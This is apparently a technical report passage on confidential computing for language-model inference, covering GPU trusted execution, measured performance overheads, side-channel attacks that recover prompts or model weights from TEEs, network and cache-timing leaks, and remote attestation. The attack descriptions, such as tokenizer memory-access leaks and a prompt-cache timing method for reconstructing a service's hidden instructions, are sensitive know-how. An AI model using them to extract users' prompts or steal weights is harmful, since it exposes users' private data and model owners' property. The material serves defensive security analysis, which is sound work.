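Uncertainty about whether HBM is encrypted matters little against host software, because access control can keep the host out of GPU memory without encryption. It would matter more if an attacker had physical access. HBM has no socket where an attacker could fit an interposer, and reaching its connections would mean opening the package. This makes an attack much harder, but encryption would provide a second defense if an attacker got that far. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats confidential mode is meant to resist, so a model owner aiming for RAND's higher security levels would want to know whether HBM is encrypted.

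### Links between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which exchange activations over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Hopper's multi-GPU confidential mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one virtual machine. This keeps other customers' GPUs off the same links, but the traffic is unencrypted, so anyone able to tap the links could read activations computed from users' prompts.

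Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, though this feature arrived after the chips did. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software still allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine. A user later confirmed that eight worked with a newer driver, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack, which NVIDIA calls the first rack-scale trusted execution environment.

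Premise 2 therefore holds for a single GPU against host software, if the hardware and firmware work as described. With several GPUs, it also holds against someone tapping the links between them on Blackwell, but not on Hopper.

### Direct device assignment

Bounce buffers are slow because software has to encrypt each transfer and copy it through shared memory. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device into its TEE. The device can then read and write private memory directly, while hardware at each end encrypts the PCIe link. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD has an equivalent.

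Direct assignment also requires the virtual machine to trust the GPU more. With bounce buffers, a faulty or malicious GPU can read only the shared memory and whatever the virtual machine sends it. Once the virtual machine has accepted the GPU through TDISP, the GPU may be able to access private memory that the virtual machine has not sent it. This makes it more important to check the GPU's identity and firmware before accepting it.

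The processor and the GPU must both support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP as an option for Blackwell with compatible processors, firmware and drivers, but Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary support was not yet shipping for their Intel and B200 system. The measurements below all come from systems without TDISP or from papers that don't mention it.

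### Doing without one of the two TEEs

NVIDIA's design needs a TEE in both the processor and the GPU. Attaching an ordinary accelerator to a processor TEE instead would let operators use hardware they already own. But an ordinary accelerator has no built-in key to prove its identity and cannot block the host from reaching its memory, so the processor side has to block every other route to the device. Someone who taps the connection or swaps in a different device may still get the data.

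*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) compares 13 earlier designs, several of which take this approach. One of them, HIX, builds on Intel's SGX and needs changes to the processor's instructions and memory management and to the PCIe hardware. Accelerators built into the processor chip are easier to isolate because they have no exposed PCIe link or separate memory to protect, but large models usually run on separate accelerators.

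Another option is to give the accelerator only part of the calculation. Chrapek and colleagues cite Slalom, which keeps a model in a processor TEE but sends its linear layers to an untrusted GPU, protected by a probabilistic method. They consider such partial designs less secure, and note that none of the earlier work tried them on large language models.

Dhar and colleagues instead do without the processor TEE. Their prototype runs on a Huawei AI accelerator with modified firmware. The model owner and the user send it encrypted data, and the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything. Users then don't have to trust the processor, its TEE or a complete operating system. The slowdown was 0.91% on a very small language model and 0.028% on one with 8 billion parameters. The developers, most of whom work at Huawei or ETH Zurich, measured these figures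 themselves on a single accelerator. The design does not cover side-channel attacks.

Confidential inference can also run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on Intel CPUs. With the 7-billion-parameter version on one CPU, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with a machine without virtualization. At small batch sizes, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU, but the CPU's price advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128. The 70-billion-parameter version needed two CPUs and generated text more slowly than an average person reads. CPUs are therefore a reasonable choice for small models with light traffic. Intel provided funding and hardware for the study.

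### What the measurements show

Published estimates of the performance overhead of GPU confidential mode range from about 1% to more than 60%. Some of that spread comes from how the percentage is calculated. The natural definition of throughput loss is the drop divided by normal throughput, so a drop from 100 tokens per second to 80 is a 20% loss. Dividing by the throughput in confidential mode instead would give 25%.

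*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) uses the second method. Its gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% correspond to losses of 15.0% and 17.5%.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest losses, 35.0% to 62.8%, but these probably need the same correction. A true loss of 35% should make the time between tokens about 54% longer, but the paper reports an increase of only 35.2%. If it also divided by the confidential figure, the true losses were about 26% to 39%.

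| Study | Hardware | Model and serving software | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD processor, on Azure | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX, on Google Cloud | Mistral 7B; Qwen3 30B | 15.0%; 17.5% (converted) |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Intel TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | 35.0–62.8% as reported; probably 26–39% |
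| Asad and Grunseid, stock software | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3 8B, SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned | Four or eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 1.5% (four); about 3% (eight) |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5 397B, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |

Several of these authors have a commercial interest. NVIDIA sells the GPUs and advertises performance "up to 98%" of normal, a figure from the better end of its own results. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. The EnclaveX team includes employees of Scontain, whose security software is part of the system, and of the cloud provider STACKIT. They mainly wanted to show that EnclaveX adds no overhead beyond that of confidential mode, so they had no obvious reason to understate the overhead of confidential mode itself. Wang and colleagues work at Anonym, part of Mozilla.

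The difference affects budgets because an operator needs about 3% more GPUs to maintain the same output at a 3% loss, but 54% more at a 35% loss.

### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid provide the most useful explanation, because they timed individual operations on one machine and changed only whether confidential mode was on. They found that computation inside the GPU is almost unaffected and that the overhead comes from communication. Power use does not rise, and confidential mode takes up a fixed 700 megabytes of the GPU's memory, out of about 183 gigabytes.

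The first slowdown is a fixed delay each time the processor submits work to the GPU. On one B200, a submission took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 in normal mode, a difference of about 12. Producing one token can take nearly 200 submissions. Serving software can cut this number with a CUDA graph, which records a series of GPU operations so that the processor can launch them all at once. In an artificial test with 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without graphs, but only 1.04 times as long when one graph covered all of them.

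The second slowdown comes from losing the overlap between copying and computation. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the encrypted copy makes the GPU wait. This caused the 34% to 39% loss on stock software. Handling more requests at once did not reduce the loss, which was 34.4% with 16 simultaneous requests and 38.9% with 64.

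A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread fixes most of this. It cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as in normal mode. Asad and Grunseid put the remaining overhead on one GPU at under 1%, but they used a different model with 72 billion parameters. Each step takes longer on that model, so a fixed delay is a smaller share of the total. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, its median performance loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

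The third overhead, encryption on NVLink, arises only with several GPUs. Raw transfers between B200s were 11% to 18% slower. For the combined operations that models use to share results, Asad and Grunseid report a slowdown of about 10%, but their listed speeds give 13% to 16%. Total throughput falls much less because GPUs spend only part of their time communicating.

Some delays occur only at startup. Encrypted transfers from the processor to a B200 ran at about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 in normal mode. Loading 140 gigabytes of weights would therefore take 14 to 40 seconds instead of 3. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds to attest the virtual machine and the GPU, with the verifier on the same machine and some checks skipped.

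### How batching spreads a fixed cost

Serving software groups requests into batches, and each step produces one token for every request in the batch. A larger batch takes longer per step, but not in proportion, because the GPU can read the weights once and use them for the whole batch. If confidential mode adds a fixed time f to a step that normally takes time t, the throughput loss is:

loss = f / (t + f)

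Asad and Grunseid tested a 9-billion-parameter model on vLLM, another open-source serving program, with a batch of 8. A normal step took 4.51 milliseconds. With about 185 submissions per step, each taking an extra 12.25 microseconds, the formula predicts an added 2.27 milliseconds, and they measured 2.28.

The first row of the table uses their measurements. The other rows are illustrative and assume that larger batches make steps longer without changing the number of submissions. The last column shows the loss if CUDA graphs reduced the submissions to 10.

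| Batch size | Normal step | Confidential step | Added time per token | Throughput loss | Loss with 10 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.51 ms | 6.79 ms | 0.285 ms | 33.5% | 2.6% |
| 64 | 10 ms (assumed) | 12.28 ms | 0.036 ms | 18.6% | 1.2% |
| 256 | 20 ms (assumed) | 22.28 ms | 0.009 ms | 10.2% | 0.6% |

Larger batches reduce the loss considerably, but making fewer submissions reduces it more. An operator can fill a large batch only when enough users are sending requests.

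### How far this explains the disagreement

The EnclaveX results fit the pattern. Schambach and colleagues ran a small model on a fast GPU, so each step was short and a fixed delay took up a large share of it. The performance loss shrank as they raised the batch size from 1 to 64.

Wang and colleagues found a larger loss on the bigger of their two models. This apparent contradiction may arise because that model activates only about a tenth of its weights for each token, so its steps may consist of many small operations. They did not profile the causes.

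The low figures from Chrapek and colleagues are harder to explain. They used vLLM with a model similar in size to the one in the worked example and lost at most 7.5%, while Asad and Grunseid lost a third of their throughput at a batch size of 8. The two teams used different GPUs, processors and versions of vLLM. Chrapek and colleagues did not count submissions, and they compared two types of rented machine rather than one machine in two modes. Software versions can matter, since NVIDIA advises operators to use a recent release of the encryption library OpenSSL because it makes bounce buffers faster.

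With several GPUs, the effect of batch size can reverse. Asad and Grunseid found almost no loss on eight B200s with up to 8 simultaneous requests, but 5.4% with 64 or more, because NVLink traffic took up a larger share of each step. In NVIDIA's tests with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the loss also rose, from 2.0% with 4 requests to 7.5% with 128, before falling to 4.6% with 256. Using fewer GPUs can reduce the loss. Four B200s had about half the encryption loss of eight and produced 94% as many tokens.

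The length of the answer matters even more. When a model reads a prompt, its GPUs exchange activations for all the prompt's tokens at once and have to wait for the encrypted links. After that, they exchange only one token's worth per request at each step. On eight B200s, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The headline figures of 1.5% and 3% come from the longer answers, so a service that gives short replies should expect a larger loss.

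None of these studies measured a model spread over several servers. NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential mode, so data leaving the GPU has to pass through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential GPU servers, compared with 40 between ordinary ones.

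## Leaks that host software can exploit

The third premise is that side channels leak little. This section tests it against an attacker who controls the host software, including the hypervisor, but never touches the hardware. The attacker cannot read the TEE's memory directly, but decides when the confidential virtual machine runs, supplies its memory and shares a processor with it. Some attacks only observe the virtual machine, while others interfere with it and so also challenge premise 1, that the processor keeps the host out.

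Intel's and AMD's security guarantees exclude many of the side channels that come from sharing a processor. Both companies largely leave software developers to deal with them.

### Prompts recovered from memory accesses

A program can leak a prompt if the memory locations it accesses depend on the words in the prompt. The hypervisor can temporarily withdraw a page of memory from the virtual machine to detect when the virtual machine tries to use it. It can also time its own attempts to read the virtual machine's memory. Under TDX, these reads return only a fixed pattern, but the delay reveals whether the virtual machine has recently used the 64-byte line being read.

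*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines these signals to attack the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens. A tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. The entries for "Hello" and "World" are at different addresses, so the order of the accesses reveals the order of the words, even though the memory stays encrypted.

Researchers ran two small language models inside a TDX virtual machine and let the tokenizer process each prompt only once. One test used 500 ordinary questions, and another used 500 invented personal profiles.

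| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Profiles that gave up all the credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles that gave up the US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The attacker must know the model's vocabulary, which is usually public even when the weights are private. The attacker must also first find the table in memory, which took about six hours and required sending prompts to the model. The reported figures assume that this step has already succeeded. It has to be repeated only when the program restarts, so the attacker has plenty of time if the service runs for weeks. However, the tests used a virtual machine with a single processor core, and a busy server handling many prompts at once would probably produce noisier data.

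GPU confidential mode does not prevent this attack, because tokenization normally happens on the CPU. Hornetz and colleagues told Intel and several AI companies about it in November 2025. They note that Intel's threat model excludes such side channels. In its *TDXRay* bulletin, AMD likewise calls the techniques out of scope for SEV-SNP and recommends that developers write constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

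A tokenizer can avoid revealing text through its memory accesses by using a table whose accesses look the same whatever the text. Hornetz and colleagues built one for Llama 3.2's full vocabulary and found the slowdown acceptable because inference still takes most of the time. *OTRO* (2026) explores a similar defense using oblivious RAM, a family of methods for hiding which item a program is accessing. Users can confirm that a TEE has loaded such a tokenizer if the measurement covers the tokenizer.

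The model's own calculations can also leak information. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked serving software that saves time by skipping weights. In some models, only a small share of the neurons (the units that make up each layer) respond to any given token. The software reads only those neurons' weights, so which weights it reads depends on the text.

The hypervisor can observe these reads one page at a time, which reveals whether a neuron was active but not how strongly it responded. Many words could produce the same pattern, so Jo and colleagues ran their own copy of the model to rank the likely next words, then chose the first one that fitted the observations. By watching 100 neurons, they recovered prompts and answers with BLEU scores above 0.95, where 1 means a perfect match. The monitoring slowed inference by only 3.7% to 7.2%, which a customer could easily mistake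 for normal variation.

This attack works only if the attacker has the base model's weights, though it still worked when the service had added a small private adaptation. It also requires the model to run on a CPU with software that skips some weights for each token. An operator can avoid the leak by reading every weight for every token, but loses the speed gained by skipping them.

### Running a TEE one instruction at a time

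A host can also interrupt a TEE after every instruction. This technique, called single-stepping, lets the attacker time each instruction and work out what the program is doing.

*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses single-stepping to recover the architecture of neural networks running in SGX, with an accuracy of 93.6% to 97.3% depending on the software library. The attacker must know which library the model uses and be able to run the model repeatedly. The architecture is one of the model owner's secrets, but the attack does not recover the weights.

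Intel built a countermeasure against single-stepping into TDX, but according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the TDXdown attack could still single-step TDX virtual machines and count their instructions. Intel then improved the countermeasure in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, stopping all the single-stepping attacks known at the time. *TDXploit* defeated the new version by predicting the countermeasure's behavior. It single-stepped with more than 99.99% accuracy, higher than without the countermeasure. An attestation report can confirm that a machine runs version 1.5.06, but the machine would still be vulnerable to TDXploit.

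### Patterns in encrypted memory

Server processors produce the same ciphertext each time a program writes the same value to the same address. *CipherH*, by Deng, Li and colleagues, describes the resulting leak, called the ciphertext side channel, as a threat to cryptographic software. Constant-time code does not prevent it, because the attacker watches the encrypted values. CIPHERLEAKS, an attack published in 2021, used this channel to break constant-time cryptography on AMD processors. AMD rated the vulnerability medium severity and confirmed that it affected SEV-SNP.

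Attacks on cryptographic keys are a serious threat to model weights because the key that decrypts the weights may be just 32 bytes long, and anyone who steals it can decrypt a stored copy. Extracting 140 gigabytes of weights directly through a side channel at one kilobyte per second would take more than four years.

### HyperTheft

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tries to copy a model's functionality without first stealing a key. The weights stay the same after loading, but the model keeps overwriting intermediate results that depend on them. Many of these results repeat. For example, the common ReLU function turns every negative number into zero, so different negative numbers produce the same stored value and the same ciphertext.

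The attack records whether each write left the ciphertext at that address unchanged, producing a long string of ones and zeros. The string contains too little information to calculate the weights exactly, so Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network to turn it into weights for a replacement model that does the same job.

They trained this network on their own models, each trained to tell two kinds of image apart. For each model, the network received the record of ciphertext changes and learned to produce weights that worked on the same task. They then tested whether it could do this for victim models whose tasks it had never encountered.

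The attacked models included seven types of image classifier and a model that predicts stock prices. The table shows the results for images. Random guessing would score 50% with two categories and 10% with ten.

| Task | Victim's accuracy | Replacement's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two handwritten digits | 94–98% | 84–97% |
| Two types of chest X-ray | 90–95% | 83–89% |
| Two kinds of natural image | 90–95% | 77–88% |
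| Ten kinds of natural image, one set of generated weights | 90–95% | 68–85% |
| Ten kinds of natural image, 11 or 21 sets voting | 90–95% | 88–94% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 77% to 97% leaves out the weakest results with ten categories. The attacker only needs to know the model's input type and whether it predicts a category or a number, and does not need its architecture or training data. Observing one run is enough for two categories, but ten categories require at least ten runs.

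The replacement can also reduce the number of queries an ordinary copying attack needs. Starting from the generated weights, Yuan and colleagues matched the victim model's accuracy with queries numbering about 15% of the size of its training set, compared with at least 80% when starting from scratch.

The experiments were less realistic than the threat model. Yuan and colleagues simulated the observations for most victims because the tool for tracking individual writes did not work with current AMD firmware. They used a real attack tool on the vision transformer, the largest type of model, but attacked only its attention layers and assumed the other layers were public.

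HyperTheft tested no large language models and is weak evidence of a threat to them. The attack builds a separate replacement for each category, whereas Llama 3.2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000. It also depends on seeing intermediate results in encrypted CPU memory. When a model runs on a confidential GPU, most of these results stay in GPU memory, which the host cannot read even in encrypted form.

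*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes another attack, which recovers a network's weights in SGX by watching memory accesses during functions that serve a similar purpose to ReLU. The paper notes that earlier attacks based on queries alone took about 100 queries per parameter on simple networks, and reports that its method does better. At 100 queries per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would require 800 billion queries, so an attack would have to be far more efficient to threaten a large language model.

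### What ciphertext hiding closes

Ciphertext Hiding, AMD's Zen 5 feature, removes the observations that CIPHERLEAKS and HyperTheft need from host software. TDX already blocks such reads.

Older AMD processors lack this protection. Park and colleagues write that a microcode patch can mitigate CIPHERLEAKS, while Yuan and colleagues write that a fix that randomizes saved registers is slow and that vendors have not adopted it. That fix would also not protect a model's intermediate results in ordinary memory. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to those results before the program stores them, since neural networks tolerate small errors.

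Ciphertext Hiding also doesn't protect against an attacker who monitors the connection to the memory modules. Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract signing keys from constant-time code on a Zen 5 machine with the feature.

It also doesn't hide page accesses or timing. AMD's *SNPeek* bulletin responds to a toolkit that measures such leaks on SEV-SNP, and lists a second Zen 5 feature, PMC Virtualization, which concerns the processor's performance counters. Researchers have also found leaks through the prefetcher, which loads data before a program requests it. AMD's *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack* describes this work. Other researchers have found leaks through the controls that divide cache space and memory bandwidth among virtual machines, and AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* places these leaks outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

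### Attacks that change what the virtual machine does

The hypervisor normally delivers interrupts, which are signals that make the processor pause and handle an event. When certain interrupts arrive, the virtual machine's own software changes values that a program is using. Heckler, a 2024 attack, bypassed login checks on both TDX and SEV-SNP by sending one of these interrupts at the right moment. The attack works without breaking memory encryption, because the virtual machine itself makes the harmful change. The main fix was an update to Linux inside the virtual machine.

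CacheWarp, a 2023 attack, makes the processor lose data that a program has just written. A new value may sit in a cache for a while before reaching main memory. If the attack discards it there, the program later reads the old value. Suppose a login check starts by setting its result to "allowed" and changes it to "refused" when the password is wrong. Losing the second write lets the attacker in. Unmitigated Risk describes CacheWarp as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. The attack also breaks freshness, which AMD's design is supposed to provide against host software. AMD released a microcode update for the affected processors that support SEV-SNP.

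StackWarp affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. As The Hacker News (2026) reports, it lets a malicious host change a virtual machine's stack pointer, a register that tracks where a program keeps its working data and the addresses it will return to. An attacker can use this to run code inside the virtual machine.

These attacks are probably more dangerous to a model owner than HyperTheft. An attacker who gains administrator access inside the virtual machine can read prompts before tokenization and copy the exact weights before they reach the GPU. The size of the model also matters much less than it does for HyperTheft.

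CVE-2024-56161 is a flaw in how AMD processors verify updates to their microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. The processor should accept only updates that AMD has signed, but Google found in 2025 that the signature check used an insecure hash. A security notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing describes how researchers forged signatures for patches of their choice and loaded microcode that AMD had not signed. A processor running altered microcode cannot be relied on to enforce any of its access checks.

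An attacker needs administrator rights on the host to exploit AMD's microcode flaw. This would make the flaw less alarming on an ordinary server, but confidential computing is supposed to protect data from administrators, as heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* notes. AMD fixed the flaw with a microcode update and, according to the notice, had received no reports of real attacks.

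### What network traffic reveals

The purpose of a TEE is to prevent the host from reading prompts, so the attacks above defeat the protection customers pay for. Other leaks affect any online AI service. Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length or timing. Anyone watching the connection, such as an internet provider, can estimate the length of a prompt and its answer from the volume of traffic.

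Streaming reveals more because many services send each token as soon as the model produces it. If every token travels in its own message with a fixed amount of extra data, the message sizes reveal the token lengths. An answer beginning "You have diabetes" might appear as tokens of 3, 5 and 9 characters, counting spaces, while "You have pneumonia" and "You have hepatitis" would both appear as 3, 5 and 10. An observer who saw 3, 5 and 10 could rule out diabetes but would need more of the answer to tell pneumonia from hepatitis.

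A service can make this harder by padding messages to a standard size, which uses more bandwidth, or by sending several tokens together, which makes users wait longer. Sending the whole answer at once hides the individual token lengths but still reveals the approximate total length unless the service pads the answer.

The delay before an answer can also leak information. Some services save the key-value cache from one prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way, so the second answer arrives sooner. An attacker can send guesses at a prompt and see which ones get a quick response. *Spill The Beans* (2025) describes earlier studies that used such delays to reconstruct other users' prompts or a service's hidden instructions. A TEE does not prevent this, because the attacker is using the service normally. Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents leaks between customers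 but saves less computation, because customers can't reuse each other's cached work.

An attacker can also read a model's answers on an ordinary computer by watching the program that turns tokens back into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) demonstrates this through the processor's cache on a laptop and a desktop with default settings. TEEs have the same weakness because they run much of the same software.

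A malicious host can also count the encrypted transfers between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, because it handles them. Serving software normally copies new tokens back after each step, so the host could probably estimate the length of an answer even if the service padded its network traffic.

### Whether patching is enough

There is some evidence that vendors fix these flaws as researchers find them. AMD fixed its signature check, and reviews by Intel, Google and Microsoft have found vulnerabilities in the TDX module. But a fix does not protect a user whose prompt goes to a machine without it, so users also need a way to tell which machines have the fix.

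| Weakness | Fix | What an attestation report can show |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer accesses (TDXRay) | A tokenizer with uniform memory accesses | That the TEE loaded it, if the measurement covers it |
| Single-stepping (TDXdown) | TDX module 1.5.06, since defeated by TDXploit | The module version |
| Ciphertext patterns | Ciphertext Hiding on Zen 5 | Whether the feature is on |
| Injected interrupts (Heckler) | Updated Linux in the virtual machine | The updated system, if the measurement covers it |
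| Lost writes (CacheWarp) | AMD microcode update | The microcode version |
| Forged microcode (CVE-2024-56161) | AMD microcode update | The microcode version |

A version number protects customers only if the verifier rejects old versions. SGX.Fail, a 2022 study cited by Unmitigated Risk, found that vulnerable machines still counted as trusted months after researchers disclosed the flaws. An operator who wanted to attack customers could leave such a machine unpatched.

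Leaks from shared hardware are harder to patch, and vendors that call them out of scope have not committed to patching them. Developers can hide one tokenizer's memory accesses in software, but they would have to do the same for every other part of the program that handles secrets. Hornetz and colleagues also suggest that the virtual machine watch for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses. That might catch their own attack, but Jo and colleagues designed theirs to cause few extra interruptions.

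Hornetz and colleagues conclude that fully removing the cache leaks they found would require changes to the processor. They propose that caches separate data that has the same address but different encryption keys, so that the host's attempts to read a line no longer reveal whether the virtual machine has used it. Customers would have to wait for new chips, and the change would not stop the hypervisor from tracking which pages the virtual machine uses.

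## Remote attestation and what a signed report proves

Premises 4 and 5 concern the attestation report. It must come from genuine hardware and describe the software the TEE loaded, and it must belong to the machine at the other end of the connection.

### One exchange, from nonce to key

The usual names for the participants come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. Its main roles are:

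- The attester is the system that produces the report, in this case the TEE.
- The endorser, usually the hardware manufacturer, certifies the attester's signing key.
- The reference value provider supplies the measurements to expect from approved firmware and software.
- The verifier checks the report against those values and issues a verdict.
- The relying party acts on the verdict, for instance by sending a prompt or releasing a key.

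In one of the document's examples, a manufacturer wants to hide a machine-learning model from the customers who own the devices it runs on. The manufacturer's service releases the decryption key only after the device passes attestation. The same exchange works in a cloud. Suppose a model owner has stored encrypted weights with a cloud provider, and a confidential virtual machine needs the key. The relying party is the owner's key broker, a program that holds the key and controls who gets it.

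1. **Nonce.** The broker sends the virtual machine a fresh random number.
2. **Launch measurement.** By this point the processor has already measured the virtual machine. It hashed the machine's initial contents while loading them into memory, before any of the machine's own code ran. The host supplied those contents but cannot change the hash.
3. **Signed report.** Software in the virtual machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and asks for a report containing the result. On AMD processors, the security firmware adds the measurement and signs the report. On Intel processors, the TDX module assembles the report and a separate SGX enclave signs it.
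4. **Certificate chain.** The verifier checks the signature, then checks the certificate for the signing key. Another key signed that certificate, and the verifier follows the chain up to a root certificate that the manufacturer has published.
5. **Reference values.** The verifier compares the measurements, firmware versions and settings with the approved ones.
6. **Verdict.** The verifier sends its verdict to the broker, which applies its own rules. It might refuse a perfectly good TEE because the customer's license has expired.
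7. **Key release.** The broker encrypts the weights' key with the public key from step 3. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key, so the host learns nothing by copying the message.

Cloud providers' key-management services can act as the broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe policies under which such a service decrypts data only for a TEE that has passed attestation.

In this exchange the key starts outside the TEE, whereas at RAND's higher security levels it should be created in the TEE and stay there. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a broker that runs in a confidential virtual machine, so the key passes from one TEE to another. This is closer to RAND's requirement, but the model owner creates the key and may still have a copy.

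### What the report contains

TDX and SEV-SNP reports have different formats but much the same purpose. The table lists the main fields.

| Content | Name in TDX | Name in SEV-SNP | What the verifier can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD | MEASUREMENT | A virtual machine that started with altered contents |
| Later measurements | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None | Unapproved software loaded later, if something measured it |
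| Firmware versions | TEE_TCB_SVN; MRSEAM (a hash of the TDX module) | REPORTED_TCB | Old firmware or microcode with known flaws |
| Debug setting | A bit in TDATTRIBUTES | A bit in POLICY | A virtual machine whose memory the host may read for debugging |
| Platform settings | None in the report itself | PLATFORM_INFO | A machine with Ciphertext Hiding switched off, for example |
| Data chosen by the software | REPORTDATA (64 bytes) | REPORT_DATA (64 bytes) | Old reports and reports from other machines, if the software includes a nonce and a key |

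A TEE in debug mode or with outdated firmware can still produce a correctly signed report, so the verifier also has to check the report's fields for either problem and reject the report if it finds one. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) makes both checks compulsory and allows no verdict between pass and fail. The framework is a public draft from MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary.

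No field shows where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

### Launch measurements and later ones

A launch measurement covers only what the virtual machine contained when it started. Confidential AI reports this problem with Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops programs across many machines. The programs arrive after launch, so two different programs on the same virtual machine have the same launch measurement. If the broker relied only on that measurement, either program could obtain the other's key.

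TDX therefore has four runtime registers that software can extend while the virtual machine is running. Nobody can write a chosen value to such a register. Software can only combine the old value with a new measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Suppose a virtual machine loads an operating system kernel K and then a serving program S. A register that started at 0 now contains H(H(0 ‖ K) ‖ S), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. If the machine had loaded spyware X in between, the register would contain H(H(H(0 ‖ K) ‖ X) ‖ S), and no later measurement could restore the approved value. The software also keeps a readable list of what it loaded. The verifier recomputes the register's value from this list and checks that it matches the one in the signed report.

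SEV-SNP has no such registers. Operators can add a virtual TPM, a software copy of the security chip that stores similar registers on ordinary computers. Unmitigated Risk warns that a virtual TPM is only as trustworthy as the software that hosts it. If it runs in the hypervisor, the customer is trusting the host again. Operators can avoid this by running it inside the confidential virtual machine, at the highest of SEV-SNP's four privilege levels.

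Runtime measurements are weaker evidence than the launch measurement because software takes them. Birkholz and colleagues describe a series of layers in which each piece of software measures the next before starting it. A verifier who relies on the last entry has to trust every earlier layer, and a compromised kernel can leave its own additions out of the measurements.

A program's settings matter as well as its code, since the same serving program might save every prompt if someone starts it with a different option. Confidential AI's broker withholds the key from an approved program if it was started with unapproved options.

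All of these comparisons require reference values, which are often hard to obtain. Unmitigated Risk attributes the limited success of TPMs to this problem, since they shipped in millions of computers but nobody built a system to distribute the correct values. It also cites a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, in which 84% of respondents called validating attestation their top challenge. A standard format for reference values, CoRIM, was still a draft in March 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

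Whoever sets the reference values decides which software counts as approved. Spina and colleagues therefore have the platform vendor set the values for the kernel and monitoring software, while the customer sets those for its own programs. This prevents a dishonest administrator working for the customer from approving a modified kernel.

### Checking 100 gigabytes of weights

The weights could go through the same process, but hashing them at startup would be slow. Spina and colleagues note that weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes and call the resulting delay unacceptable. At 2 gigabytes per second, for example, a processor core would take 70 seconds to hash a 140-gigabyte model.

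They recommend authenticated encryption instead. The model owner encrypts the weights in a form that includes a MAC, a short code that reveals any alteration. The TEE has to decrypt the weights anyway, and decryption fails if someone has changed them, so a separate pass over the file is unnecessary. If the owner encrypts the file in pieces, each MAC should also cover the piece's position, or the host could swap two pieces undetected.

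Spina and colleagues consider successful decryption as good as hashing for showing that the weights are intact. That seems right for the model owner, who knows what it encrypted with each key. However, it shows only that someone with the key encrypted the file. If the owner used one key for two versions of a model, the host could supply the older version and the check would pass.

Users don't have the key and can't tell which model the TEE decrypted. The framework also calls for recording a hash of the weights as evidence and having the publisher sign a list of the model's files, including the tokenizer. Users could then check that the service runs the model it advertises.

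### Adding the GPU

A processor's report does not cover the GPU, which has its own firmware and signing key. The GPU therefore produces a separate report of its model, firmware version and confidential-mode status. NVIDIA's online verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, checks these reports and returns a signed verdict. A customer can also check the GPU's certificate chain directly.

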